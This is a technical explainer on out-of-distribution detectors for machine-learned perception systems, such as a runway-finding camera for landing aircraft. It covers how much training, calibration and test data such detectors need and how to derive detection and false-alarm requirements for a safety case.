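# How much data an out-of-distribution detector needs, and how to argue it in a safety case

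## What an out-of-distribution detector does and why its data is hard to judge

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is a program that runs alongside a machine-learned component, called the monitored model, and checks whether incoming inputs resemble the data the model was built on. It scores how much each input differs from that reference data and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Engineers add such detectors because a neural network returns an answer for any input, including kinds of input it was never tested on, and often does so with high confidence even when the answer is wrong.

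### A camera that finds the runway

An aircraft on final approach can estimate its position using a forward-looking camera. A neural network locates the runway in each image, and other software works out the aircraft's position from where the runway appears. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built the first half of such a system, a network that draws a box around the runway. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, trained a related network to find the runway's corners. They note that an error of more than two pixels can shift the estimated position by hundreds of metres.

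The detector receives the same image, before the network processes it. Dario and colleagues used a detector that reduces the image to four numbers: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the grey levels are) and the amount of edges. During development they computed these numbers for every training image, fitted a curve to the distribution of each, and marked off the extreme values, for example at the 1% quantile. In flight, the alarm is triggered if any of an image's four numbers falls in the marked-off range.

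Most detectors use a function s to turn the input x into a score, and raise an alarm if s(x) is greater than a threshold t. Some papers reverse the sign, so that a low score raises the alarm. A strict threshold removes more of the images on which the network might fail, but it also leaves the aircraft without a usable answer more often. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, describe the threshold as a trade-off between the network's performance and its availability.

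The system also needs a fallback for when the detector raises an alarm. Torens and colleagues flew a drone as a stand-in for an air taxi and used a network to detect people on the landing pad. A software switch treated the network's output as trustworthy only while the drone was within its permitted operating conditions and the OOD detector raised no alarm. For the runway camera, the fallback could be to discard the position estimate and rely on other instruments, or to break off the landing and go around. Going around is safe but expensive, so the rate of needless alarms matters almost as much as the rate of missed ones.

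### Three families of detector, and the data each consumes

*Simple image statistics.* Torens and colleagues chose the same four properties after interviewing experts on machine perception. Brightness is the mean grey value divided by 255. Saturation is the mean of the saturation channel, scaled the same way. Entropy is −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i) divided by its maximum of 8, where p(i) is the share of pixels with grey value i. The edge value is the share of pixels that stay above a fixed level after an edge filter. This kind of detector needs only normal images, with no labels and no access to the monitored model. Separate limits on the four properties miss odd combinations of individually ordinary values, so Torens and colleagues also used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the centre of the data while allowing for the data's spread and correlations. The weakness of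 these statistics is that a lorry parked on the runway hardly changes any of them.

Some detectors use the model's features, the long list of internal numbers that a neural network computes from an image on the way to its answer. One well-known method, tested in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022), fits Gaussian distributions to the features of the training images and scores a new image by its Mahalanobis distance from them. Another draws the smallest boxes that contain the training features and rejects any image whose features fall outside. Both methods need the training images and the finished model. Retraining the model changes the features, so the developers then have to fit and test the detector again. Dario and colleagues would not call these OOD detectors, since an alarm may come from a strange image or from the model's poor handling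 of a familiar one. Valentin and colleagues have a recent variant for runway images. They break the features into 512 recurring patterns, and a classifier that uses only 34 of them decides whether the model has found enough of the runway to be trusted. The classifier has to learn from abnormal images as well as normal ones, while the distance methods can do without abnormal images.

Some detectors score an image by its reconstruction error, using an autoencoder. An autoencoder is a pair of networks, one that compresses an image into a much shorter list of numbers and one that rebuilds the image from that list. The score is the mean squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image. Developers train the pair on normal images and hope that it will rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) used this method in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, for a simulated emergency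 braking system for pedestrians. Bouman and Heskes (2025) showed in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* that an autoencoder can also rebuild unfamiliar inputs well. A linear autoencoder projects every input onto a flat surface fitted through the training data, and it reproduces any point already on that surface with zero error. The surface has no edge, so a point on it can be arbitrarily far from every training example and still score zero. Bouman and Heskes found similar behaviour in non-linear autoencoders, on artificial data and on real images.

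Adding more normal training images does not fix the linear case, because the surface extends beyond the data no matter how many points lie on it. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) reports that the conditions under which such detectors are reliable are still insufficiently understood. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors in reinforcement learning, warns against treating reconstruction error as a calibrated probability that something is abnormal.

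### One image or a window of images

The detectors described so far score one input at a time. Others compare a window of recent inputs, as a group, with the training data. In *Combine and Conquer*, Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024) treat both as statistical tests. A single-input detector tests whether an image could have come from the distribution of normal inputs, while a window detector tests whether the window and a reference set come from the same distribution. To measure the shift, they score every image in both sets, draw the cumulative distribution of each set of scores, and take the largest gap between the two curves (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic).

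A window can reveal a slow drift, such as dirt gathering on a lens, even when each image passes on its own. Using a window delays detection, so *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) examines how small the window can be. In *Keep your Distance*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues set a window size for simulated driving data using power analysis, which gives the sample size needed to tell two distributions apart with a chosen probability. The result was 91 samples, and they added a 30% margin and settled on 120 frames, or four seconds of video. An airliner approaching at 70 metres per second covers 280 metres in that time. Using windows also reduces the number of test samples, since 12,000 frames make only 100 separate windows of that length.

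### Three regions that do not coincide

"Normal" can mean three different things, and it helps to picture them as regions on a map of all possible images.

The largest region is the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which the system is meant to work. For their runway network, Dario and colleagues specified, among other things, a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and clear daylight. Inside the ODD they draw a smaller region for in-distribution data, meaning images from the same distribution as the training data. The third region is the model scope, the images on which the network's answer is acceptable. It only partly overlaps the in-distribution region, because the network's answer is acceptable on some images outside that region and unacceptable on some inside it.

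Each mismatch has its own kind of input:

- **Outside the ODD:** an approach in fog. A weather report may reveal this without any look at the image.
- **Inside the ODD but out of distribution:** a clear-day approach to a runway in red desert, when every training airport lay among green fields.
- **Out of distribution but inside the model scope:** the same desert approach, if the network finds the runway anyway. An alarm here costs availability and gains nothing.
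- **In distribution but outside the model scope:** an ordinary approach, much like thousands in the training data, on which the network boxes a taxiway instead of the runway.

Developers can choose to define the in-distribution region inside the ODD, but real data may not fit that definition. Dario and colleagues checked a public set of 12,212 runway training images against their limits on the aircraft's position and attitude, kept the 7,868 that fell within the limits, and dropped the rest. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) make similar distinctions for a car that reads European traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD, while a rare European sign is inside it but poorly covered by the data. There is a further gap when the data covers a sign but the model still fails to learn it in training.

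Even a flawless OOD detector lets through ordinary images that the network gets wrong. To measure how much this matters, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector using the known labels of 27 test sets, with two network designs, and counted how many of the networks' errors it caught. The median share caught was below 93% on sets of entirely new objects, the most favourable case. The detector did worse on altered images and deliberate attacks.

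The edge of the in-distribution region is also vague. In an example from Guérin and colleagues, brightening a set of photographs lowers a classifier's accuracy from 94% to 80%, and no rule settles whether the brightened photographs are out of distribution. Under a European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) definition quoted by Torens and colleagues, data collected at a different time or in a different environment is likely to be out of distribution. Taken literally, that covers almost every image an aircraft will record in service. Whoever specifies a detector therefore has to say which differences should trigger it.

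### Kinds of shift and kinds of error

A covariate shift is a change in how inputs look, such as that caused by fog, blur or a lower sun. In Hodge and colleagues' formal definition, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes while the relation between input and correct answer, p(y|x), stays the same. A semantic shift is a change in what inputs contain, such as a type of object that the training data lacked, like construction vehicles on the runway. The distinction matters for data collection because a developer can add artificial fog to an existing image and keep its label, but has to anticipate new types of object before collecting examples of them.

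A missed detection is an input that should have raised an alarm but didn't. A false alarm is an alarm on an input that should have passed. Both definitions depend on which region of inputs the detector is meant to accept. If that region is the model scope, three more measures apply, each a share of all inputs. The safety gain is the share on which the model errs and the detector raises an alarm. The residual hazard is the share on which the model errs and the detector raises no alarm. The availability cost is the share on which the model is correct but the detector raises an alarm. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the model's error rate.

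### The datasets involved

A full development uses six sets of data.

| Dataset | Contents | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitored model's training data | Labelled images from inside the ODD | Teaches the model, and so fixes what counts as in-distribution |
| Detector's training data | Usually normal images, often the same ones | Fits the curves, distances or autoencoder |
| Calibration data | Other normal images | Sets the alarm threshold and nothing else |
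| Normal test data | Fresh normal images | Gives the false-alarm rate |
| Shifted test data | Images with fog, blur, new objects and so on | Gives a detection rate for each condition included |
| Verification data | Normal and shifted images that the developers never see | Lets independent testers check the result once |

Published work often merges some of these. Dario and colleagues used the runway network's training images both to fit the curves of their four-number detector and to set its thresholds. With four simple curves, the harm is probably small. An autoencoder is riskier because it tends to rebuild its own training images better than new ones, so a threshold based on its scores for those images will be too strict and cause false alarms in service.

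The practice of keeping verification data separate comes from safety engineering. Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS, a University of York method for assuring machine-learned components. AMLAS divides data into development, internal test and verification sets, and the verification set must not influence training. Once developers have adjusted a detector in response to a test set, good results on that set are weaker evidence that the detector will work on new data.

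### What a safety case is

The results of this testing go into a safety case. ASEMS Online's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, follows Defence Standard 00-056 in defining a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that makes a convincing and understandable case that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. In practice, engineers break a broad claim (the landing system is acceptably safe) into narrower ones (the detector catches fog too dense for the network) until they can support each one with evidence a reviewer can inspect, such as a test report or a description of how the team collected its data.

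Reviewers then look for defeaters, specific reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. One defeater for the claim about fog is that all the fog in the test set was artificial. Hodge and colleagues also want the safety case to show that the system will keep operating safely after deployment, with monitoring to reveal when an assumption no longer holds.

### Why the two error rates need different evidence

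Dadalto and colleagues model the inputs received in use as a mixture, q = (1 − β)p + βv, where p is the distribution of the training data, v is the distribution of everything else, and β is the share of inputs that come from v. The false-alarm rate is the probability that the detector raises an alarm on an input from p, and the missed-detection rate is the probability that it raises no alarm on an input from v.

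Developers can estimate the false-alarm rate by sampling p. If 1,000 independently chosen normal images produce ten alarms, the rate lies between about 0.5% and 1.8% with 95% confidence, and more images will narrow the range. Sampling is difficult because consecutive video frames are nearly identical and the operational distribution (how often each kind of input will occur in use) is unknown before deployment. Better sampling and early service data can reduce both problems.

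Nobody can sample v in this way, because it contains fog, cracked lenses, construction vehicles and things that no one has listed. Dadalto and colleagues describe the lack of a sufficiently representative set of outliers as an inherent limitation of the field. A test set of shifted images gives a detection rate only for the shifts its creators chose, in the proportions they chose. Suppose a detector catches 99% of foggy images and 20% of those taken through a frosted lens. Its detection rate is about 60% on a test set with equal numbers of each, and 91% on one with nine foggy images for every frosted one. Neither figure measures how well it detects construction vehicles.

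## Setting the requirement that the data must support

The detector at the end of the last section catches 60% of abnormal images on one test set and 91% on another. We can't judge either figure until someone states what the system needs. A usable requirement specifies which inputs the detector should reject, how often it may fail to reject them, the mix of inputs that rate applies to, and the confidence the evidence must reach. It takes far less data to show that a detector catches half of all foggy images than to show that it catches 99.9% of them, and the extra data is unnecessary if the landing system can tolerate missing half.

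### Which inputs the detector should reject

Developers can design a detector to flag inputs outside the ODD, inputs unlike the training data, or inputs the model gets wrong. This choice determines what they must record about each test image. To test whether the detector flags inputs outside the ODD, they need the conditions of each image, such as weather and distance. To test whether it flags inputs unlike the training data, they need a rule for what counts as unlike. To test whether it flags model errors, they need the correct answer and the model's answer, and they must compare the two again after every retraining.

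Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, combine the ODD with a condition on the model. They start from an error rate ε that the system must stay below, and set four requirements:

1. Every input the detector accepts lies inside the ODD.
2. If the system is uncertain and reports "uncertain", that report counts as a correct output.
3. If the system is certain, its error rate is below ε.
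4. Every input the detector accepts lies inside the region where the model is certain.

The rules about uncertain and certain outputs together keep the whole system's error rate below ε. The two containment rules apply to the detector itself, and a team can check each separately. Cheng and colleagues suggest it may be enough to show that the model's error rate is below ε on the inputs the detector accepts. They prefer this to the usual calibration measures, which test whether a model that reports 90% confidence is right 90% of the time, because good calibration does not directly support a claim about safety.

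Cheng and colleagues also note that the rules are hard to test, because testers need natural data from outside the ODD and a fleet restricted to its ODD will not collect any. They propose installing the sensors first as a driver-assistance feature, while owners still drive in all conditions, and narrowing the ODD when the cars become autonomous. A model's own confidence is a poor guide to certainty, so they would check that its answer is correct and stays correct under small random changes to the input. The ODD also needs suitable wording. If the ODD is defined as "Munich", a standard image-based detector is unlikely to tell a Munich street from one in another German city.

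The requirement needs two more numbers before these rules can determine an amount of data. First, someone has to choose a limit on how often the detector may break containment. Accepting even one image of a foggy approach breaks it, but a finite sample can only put an upper limit on how often that happens. Second, the requirement needs a minimum share of inputs to accept, because a detector that rejects every input satisfies both containment rules.

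### The argument for targeting model errors

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) treated predicting a model's errors and recognising unfamiliar inputs as separate problems, and offered one simple baseline for both. Guérin and colleagues argue that only the errors matter for safety. They say detectors came to target unfamiliar inputs because researchers assumed that a model correctly handles the kinds of input in its training data and no others.

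Their 27 test sets came from three collections of small images: two of everyday photographs and one of house numbers. They paired each collection with three sets of new objects, three kinds of altered image and three kinds of deliberate attack. Simple arithmetic explains why even the perfect OOD detector described earlier missed errors on the sets of new objects. Let β be the share of inputs that show new objects, on which the model is always wrong, and let e be its error rate on normal inputs. A perfect OOD detector then catches this share of all errors:

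β / (β + (1 − β)e)

With equal numbers of new and normal images, a perfect OOD detector catches 93% of the errors for e = 7% and 79% for e = 27%. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) reports accuracies from 73% to 93% for networks with the same published weights, so much of the shortfall comes from networks too inaccurate to use in an aircraft. Even with better networks, though, the OOD target would still be unsuitable, because unfamiliar inputs are much rarer in service than in a test set. If 0.1% of inputs show new objects and the model errs on 1% of the rest, a perfect OOD detector catches only 9% of the errors.

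Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors on the same test sets, and the ranking depended on whether they counted model errors or unfamiliar inputs. The method that draws boxes around the training features was clearly the most cautious only when they counted model errors. A team that picks a detector from published OOD scores may therefore pick the wrong one. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) makes a similar appeal, after comparing methods from several research fields on a wide range of shifts.

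The choice of target also affects which data the detector should be trained on. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its own 50,000 training images, and a detector fitted to all of them learns to accept images like those 127. Guérin and colleagues removed the misclassified images before fitting the box method. The share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77% on average, and about 68% of alarms were still justified. The gain is small but consistent, and it requires no new data.

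### Objections from two directions

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to the same methods for the opposite reason. They take unfamiliarity as the goal and argue that a model's features and confidence cannot reveal it. A network that learns to tell cats from dogs keeps only what separates the two, and may confidently label an aeroplane as one of them. In one test they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from normal images with a score of 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In larger networks, keeping only the most useful features raised the score by more than ten percentage points on average. However, which features were useful depended on the kind of unfamiliar image, which developers do not know in advance.

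This objection also applies when the detector's target is model errors. A network with no class for dogs misclassifies every dog, so every dog the detector misses is also a missed error.

A detector trained directly on the model's failures might do better. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a network trained on about 64,000 photographs to predict whether an object detector had found every person in an image. The network used the object detector's features and those of a large general-purpose vision model. With the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, the object detector found 84.5% of the people in the images the network accepted, compared with 64.3% across all test images. With conventional OOD methods, the figure for accepted images was about 65%. On drawings, paintings, bad weather and other shifted images, the network's average was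 34.2%, against 32.8% for the best OOD method, and two OOD methods did better than the network on sketches. Training on failures helped a great deal with images like those in the training set but hardly at all with the shifted ones.

An error target also needs a definition of error. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023), the designers state how large a perception error the controller can tolerate, and the detector predicts when the model's error will exceed that limit. For the runway camera, the limit would be a number of pixels. Valentin and colleagues use "out of model scope" in another sense. They consider an input in scope if the model's internal representation contains the features its final stage relies on. The aircraft can check this in flight without knowing the correct answer, but the model's answer can be wrong even when the features are present.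 A requirement that mentions model scope should specify which meaning it uses.

### Measuring safety and availability together

Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost come from Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, an earlier paper with the same lead author as the argument for targeting errors. Their general definitions use two scores for what happens after each prediction, one for safety and one for progress with the mission:

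- **Safety gain** is the average safety score with the detector minus the average without it.
- **Residual hazard** is the average safety score with a perfect model minus the average with the real model and its detector.
- **Availability cost** is the average mission score without the detector minus the average with it.

If every uncaught error subtracts one safety point and every needless alarm subtracts one mission point, these become the shares of inputs defined earlier. This simplification ignores differences in severity. In Guerin and colleagues' example of a sign reader, mistaking a 30 limit for a 20 limit is much less serious than mistaking a stop sign for a 30 limit.

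A risk-coverage curve shows how such measures change with the threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs the detector accepts, and risk is the model's error rate on those inputs. In terms of the three shares,

coverage = 1 − safety gain − availability cost

risk = residual hazard / coverage

Henriksson (2023), in *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning*, uses the curve to turn a safety requirement into a threshold. His example is a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. He measures risk as 1 minus the overlap between predicted and true labels, where overlap is the area the two share divided by the area they cover together. (The thesis's formula for risk at a given threshold leaves out the "1 −".) Two requirements were an overlap of 95% and coverage of at least 50%. Without a detector, the network missed the overlap requirement. Tightening the threshold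 until the risk fell to 0.05 met both requirements, with coverage at 62%.

No threshold reached an overlap of 98%. In that case, Henriksson's options are to renegotiate the requirement, train the network further or shrink the ODD. More test data would only confirm that the requirement isn't met. His curve comes from the network's training images, so coverage on new images would probably be lower.

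### What the measures show for the runway camera

Dario and colleagues respond to the dispute over targets by using all three. Their system first checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the ODD, then applies the four-number OOD detector, and then applies a box detector to the model's features to catch likely errors. They count an image as an error if the network misses the runway or draws a box that overlaps it by less than 70%. The table gives their results on 2,212 ordinary test images of 79 new runways. The coverage and risk columns follow from the formulas above.

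| Detectors in use | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Coverage | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 100% | 20.2% |
| ODD check | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 80% | 19.6% |
| OOD detector | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 81% | 19.9% |
| Model-error detector | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 89% | 18.1% |
| ODD check and model-error detector | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 72% | 17.6% |
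| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 59% | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues note that the three together catch about half of the errors and that their gains nearly add up. But the OOD detector rejects 19% of the images for a safety gain of 0.041, and rejecting 19% at random would have given almost the same gain, 0.039. Adding it to the other two lowers coverage from 72% to 59% and does not change the risk.

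The ranking of the two detectors reverses on artificially corrupted images. With light Gaussian noise, the network erred on 31.9% of images. The OOD detector caught all of those errors, and the model-error detector caught about one in eight. But the OOD detector did so by rejecting almost every noisy image, including the 68% that the network handled correctly. Both detectors did poorly with moderate frosted blur. The network erred on 38.6% of those images, and the two detectors together left 27.5% uncaught.

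So the value of each target depends on how often corrupted images occur in service. Dario and colleagues accept the heavy losses on corrupted images because they expect such images to be rare, but they still conclude that availability is too low for a safety-critical system. It makes sense to keep an ODD limit in the requirement, because the designers promised nothing outside the ODD, and to judge performance inside it by model errors. Unfamiliarity is then a way to catch errors, and detecting it needs no separate target.

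### From a system target to a test limit

The next step is to find how many errors the system can tolerate. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) works this out for a car that must stop at stop signs on public streets in Germany. A dangerous failure occurs when the sign reader misses a stop sign and gives no warning. Engineers derive the permitted probability of such a failure, T, from the safety target for the whole function. In this example, T is 0.002, and the statistical evidence must reach a confidence of 99.99%. T limits a residual hazard because it covers all uses of the sign reader, not only those the detector accepts.

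**Testing alone.** Suppose at first that the car never leaves its ODD. The failure rate inside the ODD, p, must then be at most 0.002. Testers run the model on images with stop signs, since only those can produce this failure. In 100,000 such images, they must see fewer than 149 misses. A failure rate of exactly 0.002 would produce 200 misses on average, but the limit is lower because the testers must show with high confidence that p is at most 0.002.

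**Use outside the ODD.** The car may cross into France, or Germany may redesign its signs. Kläs and colleagues put the share of use outside the ODD at q = 0.0005, an estimate based on fleet data and expert judgement. Nobody can test the model representatively out there, so they assume that it always fails:

p(1 − q) + q ≤ T

The permitted failure rate inside the ODD drops to (0.002 − 0.0005)/0.9995, or about 0.0015, because a quarter of the allowance is reserved for conditions that the test set does not contain.

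**Detected failures.** A failure that triggers a warning no longer counts as dangerous. In the example, about 200 of the 100,000 test images produce failures, and the detector catches 85. That is 42.5%, but at 99.99% confidence the developers can claim only d = 0.30. Kläs and colleagues then write

p(1 − q − d) + q ≤ T

which raises the limit on p to 0.0021. The formula contains a slip. Detection applies only to failures inside the ODD, which make up p(1 − q) of all uses, so the first term should be p(1 − q)(1 − d). The printed version subtracts too much by pqd, about three in ten million here, and the limit is still 0.0021. With larger numbers the slip would matter, and it errs on the unsafe side. At q = 5% and d = 90%, the printed factor is 0.05 and the correct one is 0.095, so the formula would understate the undetected failures inside the ODD by nearly half.

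If the system catches a share D of the uses outside the ODD, the last term shrinks to q(1 − D). Kläs and colleagues suppose that half of those uses happen abroad and that a GPS check catches 99% of them, so D = 0.495 and the limit on p rises to 0.0025. An image detector could not replace the GPS check here because it could not tell one city from another.

**Label errors.** If a labeller and the model both overlook a stop sign, the test counts a success. Kläs and colleagues assume the worst case, in which every wrong label hides a failure, so they subtract the label error rate of 0.001 from each limit.

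| What the argument includes | Limit on p | Limit on the measured rate with 0.1% wrong labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing alone | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| And use outside the ODD | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| And detected failures | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| And the GPS check | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

In the simplest case, the number of misses allowed in 100,000 images falls from below 149 to below 64, so careful relabelling may help more than many extra images. The two lower figures in the last column are also somewhat lenient, because they were calculated as if the detector catches 30% of the failures hidden by wrong labels. The developers measured that 30% only on failures they could see, and Kläs and colleagues note that images that are hard to label are often hard for the model too. If the detector catches none of the hidden failures, the limit of 0.0011 falls to about 0.0007.

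### The detection rate the system needs

The same inequality can give the requirement for the detector. Suppose testing has shown that the model fails on p = 0.1% of inputs inside the ODD, and that 0.5% of use falls outside it, ten times the share in the original example. The target is still 0.002, and the developers claim no credit for failures caught inside the ODD. Then

0.001 × 0.995 + 0.005 × (1 − D) ≤ 0.002

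The first term uses up almost half of the target. The rest allows 1 − D to be at most 0.201, so the detector must catch about 80% of the inputs from outside the ODD. Small changes to the assumptions move this figure a long way:

| Use outside the ODD | Model failures inside the ODD | Detection rate needed outside the ODD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | None |
| 0.25% | 0.1% | 60% |
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 80% |
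| 1% | 0.1% | 90% |
| 0.5% | 0.15% | 90% |
| 0.5% | 0.2% | 99.8% |

If the model's failure rate inside the ODD is much higher than 0.2%, no detection rate outside it is high enough. An expert's guess about how often cars leave the ODD can therefore affect the size of the test set as much as any statistical choice. When the guess is uncertain, the developers should use the high end of its range.

Like the detection rates for foggy and frosted images, the 80% is an average that depends on how often each condition occurs. Requiring 80% for each listed condition separately removes this dependence for those conditions but multiplies the number of test inputs needed. It does not cover conditions missing from the list. Kläs and colleagues doubt that anyone can justify an overall detection rate for a learned detector.

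### A separate limit on false alarms

A detector that raises an alarm for every input satisfies every inequality above, and automatic tuning can produce one. Dang and colleagues at first chose thresholds by maximising the F1 score, an average of the share of errors caught and the share of alarms that are justified. In 116 of 864 experiments, the chosen threshold rejected every sample in the evaluation set.

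False alarms can also be dangerous. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car that brakes for pedestrians, with a detector that stops the car when image contrast falls too low or when objects appear implausibly. They ran 53 drives with various image faults. Scored frame by frame, the detector caught about three-quarters of the errors at an availability cost of only 0.065. Scored over whole drives, it prevented only half of the accidents and eliminated 80% of the driving time, because the first alarm ended the drive. The faults were deliberate and the detector was simple, so the 80% figure is weak evidence about real cars, but the gap between the frame-by-frame and whole-drive results is useful.

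Guerin and colleagues' other example is a drone that has lost its position and must choose a place to land. If the detector rejects every candidate, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is, possibly over a road. When they scored the detector on its ability to reject unsafe landing zones, it had a safety gain of 0.805 and a residual hazard of 0.195. When they scored the place where the drone would actually land, the safety gain was 0.108 and the residual hazard 0.212. On some images the detector made the outcome worse by rejecting a good landing zone.

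The harm from needless alarms can go into the same inequality as the missed detections. Let a be the share of all inputs that cause a false alarm, and let w be the harm of one false alarm relative to one dangerous failure:

p(1 − q) + q(1 − D) + wa ≤ T

If an unnecessary emergency stop does one-hundredth of the harm of a missed stop sign in the 80% example, false alarms on 5% of inputs make the last term 0.0005 and raise the required detection rate from 80% to 90%. False alarms on 10% of inputs raise it to 99.9%. Lowering the threshold to catch more outside inputs also raises the false-alarm rate a, so a stricter detector can make the car less safe.

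Even when the fallback is harmless, the requirement should limit how often false alarms interrupt operation, in a unit the operator cares about. For the runway camera, that unit is the approach. Flying from 3 to 0.08 nautical miles at 70 metres per second takes 77 seconds, or about 2,300 frames at 30 frames per second. If a single alarm forces a go-around and frames are independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per frame would interrupt 90% of approaches. To interrupt no more than one approach in a hundred, the rate would have to be about four in a million frames. Real alarms cluster because neighbouring frames look alike, so fewer approaches would be interrupted than this calculation suggests. The developers can avoid guessing how many fewer by stating the limit per approach and testing it on complete approaches.

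## Choosing the training data and setting the alarm threshold

Once the requirement specifies which inputs to reject and how many false alarms the operator can accept, the developers need data to fit the detector and separate data to set its threshold. They first have to decide whether to include any abnormal images in the training data.

### Normal data only, or abnormal examples as well

A detector can learn from normal images alone. Reehorst and Schniter (2025), in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, work under this restriction and assume no knowledge of abnormal inputs. The methods they build on train a network to distinguish altered versions of the normal images, for example by predicting how far each image has been rotated. Such a detector isn't biased towards any particular kind of abnormal input, but it also isn't trained to recognise which differences matter to the aircraft.

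Outlier exposure adds abnormal examples. The developers collect a second set of images, the outliers, that have nothing to do with the task, and train the monitored model on both sets with a combined loss:

loss = error on normal images + λ × (distance from "no idea" on outliers)

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers. The second is smallest when the model gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K. λ sets the balance between the two terms. In service, low confidence on an input raises the alarm. *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also describes a variant that blends a normal image with an outlier, pixel by pixel, to produce in-between examples. For street scenes, developers often cut objects out of other photographs and paste them onto the road, according to the survey *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous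 Driving* (2025).

A more direct option is to add an "abnormal" output to the model. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant-disease classifiers, treats this option's performance as a rough upper bound on what is achievable, because it assumes that the developers have already identified and labelled the abnormal inputs.

All these methods depend on a detector trained on some abnormal inputs being able to recognise others. How well this works depends heavily on the outliers used for training. *RODEO* (2025) compared several sources of outliers on nine sets of normal images. The table shows five of them, scored from 0 to 100, where 50 is no better than guessing.

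| Normal images | Random noise as outliers | General photographs as outliers | Outliers generated to suit the normal images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyday photographs (CIFAR-10) | 64.4 | 87.3 | 87.4 |
| Handwritten digits | 60.1 | 90.0 | 99.4 |
| Industrial products | 41.9 | 64.6 | 61.5 |
| Head CT scans | 59.0 | 61.8 | 87.3 |
| Covid-19 scans | 40.7 | 62.7 | 79.6 |

General photographs work well as outliers when the normal images are also everyday photographs. On head scans they are barely better than noise, presumably because a picture of a dog is so unlike any scan that the detector learns nothing about subtle abnormalities. Runway images are also specialised, so a large public photograph collection is a doubtful source of outliers for them. Aerial images of roads, canals and taxiways would be more similar to runway images.

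Training with synthetic outliers can work almost as well as training with real ones. In a test reported in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), an object detector trained with synthetic outliers scored 88.7 at recognising unfamiliar objects, against 90.2 for one trained with real outliers from a large public collection. Hodge and colleagues review other ways to generate outliers, including one that places new objects into images, so that people can look at the examples and see what the detector gets wrong. These results concern new objects, so they are weak evidence about detecting fog or a cracked lens.

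Outlier exposure can also harm the monitored model. Li and colleagues trained two identical networks on everyday photographs, one normally and one with outlier exposure. The second network was better at detecting new objects on most test sets, though not on handwritten digits, which look unlike the other images. But its accuracy on altered versions of the familiar objects was more than ten percentage points lower. Li and colleagues explain that outlier exposure makes the network uncertain over a wide range of inputs, including some it could otherwise have handled. Developers can avoid this by applying outlier exposure to a separate detector network instead of the monitored model.

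Recent reviews are cautious about how well such detectors generalise. *GAFD-CC* (2025) warns of a bias towards the types of outlier seen in training, and the driving survey notes that few researchers have studied how the choice of outliers affects the result. Hodge and colleagues warn that these detectors may do well on known kinds of abnormal input and poorly on new ones. Similarly, Zimmermann and colleagues found that training on failures hardly helped with shifted images.

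A team can use more than one detector. *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving* (Gauerhof, 2024) presents one detector that learns to recognise particular types of image noise and another for detecting anything outside the training distribution. The runway camera could similarly use a classifier trained on listed faults, such as blur and lens dirt, and a detector trained only on normal images. Their combined false-alarm rate can be as high as the sum of their individual rates, so a 1% limit for the pair would allow each detector 0.5%.

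If the developers train on abnormal images, they can test directly whether the detector generalises to new kinds of fault. They leave one kind out, such as frosted lenses, train on all the others, and measure detection on the kind they left out. Repeating this for every kind gives a rough idea of how well the detector will do on a fault nobody listed, though the listed faults may resemble one another more than they resemble an unlisted one.

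### Reusing the monitored model's training data

The monitored model's own training set is the easiest source of normal images, and the obvious one for a detector meant to flag whatever differs from that set. But any gap in the set then affects both the model and the detector.

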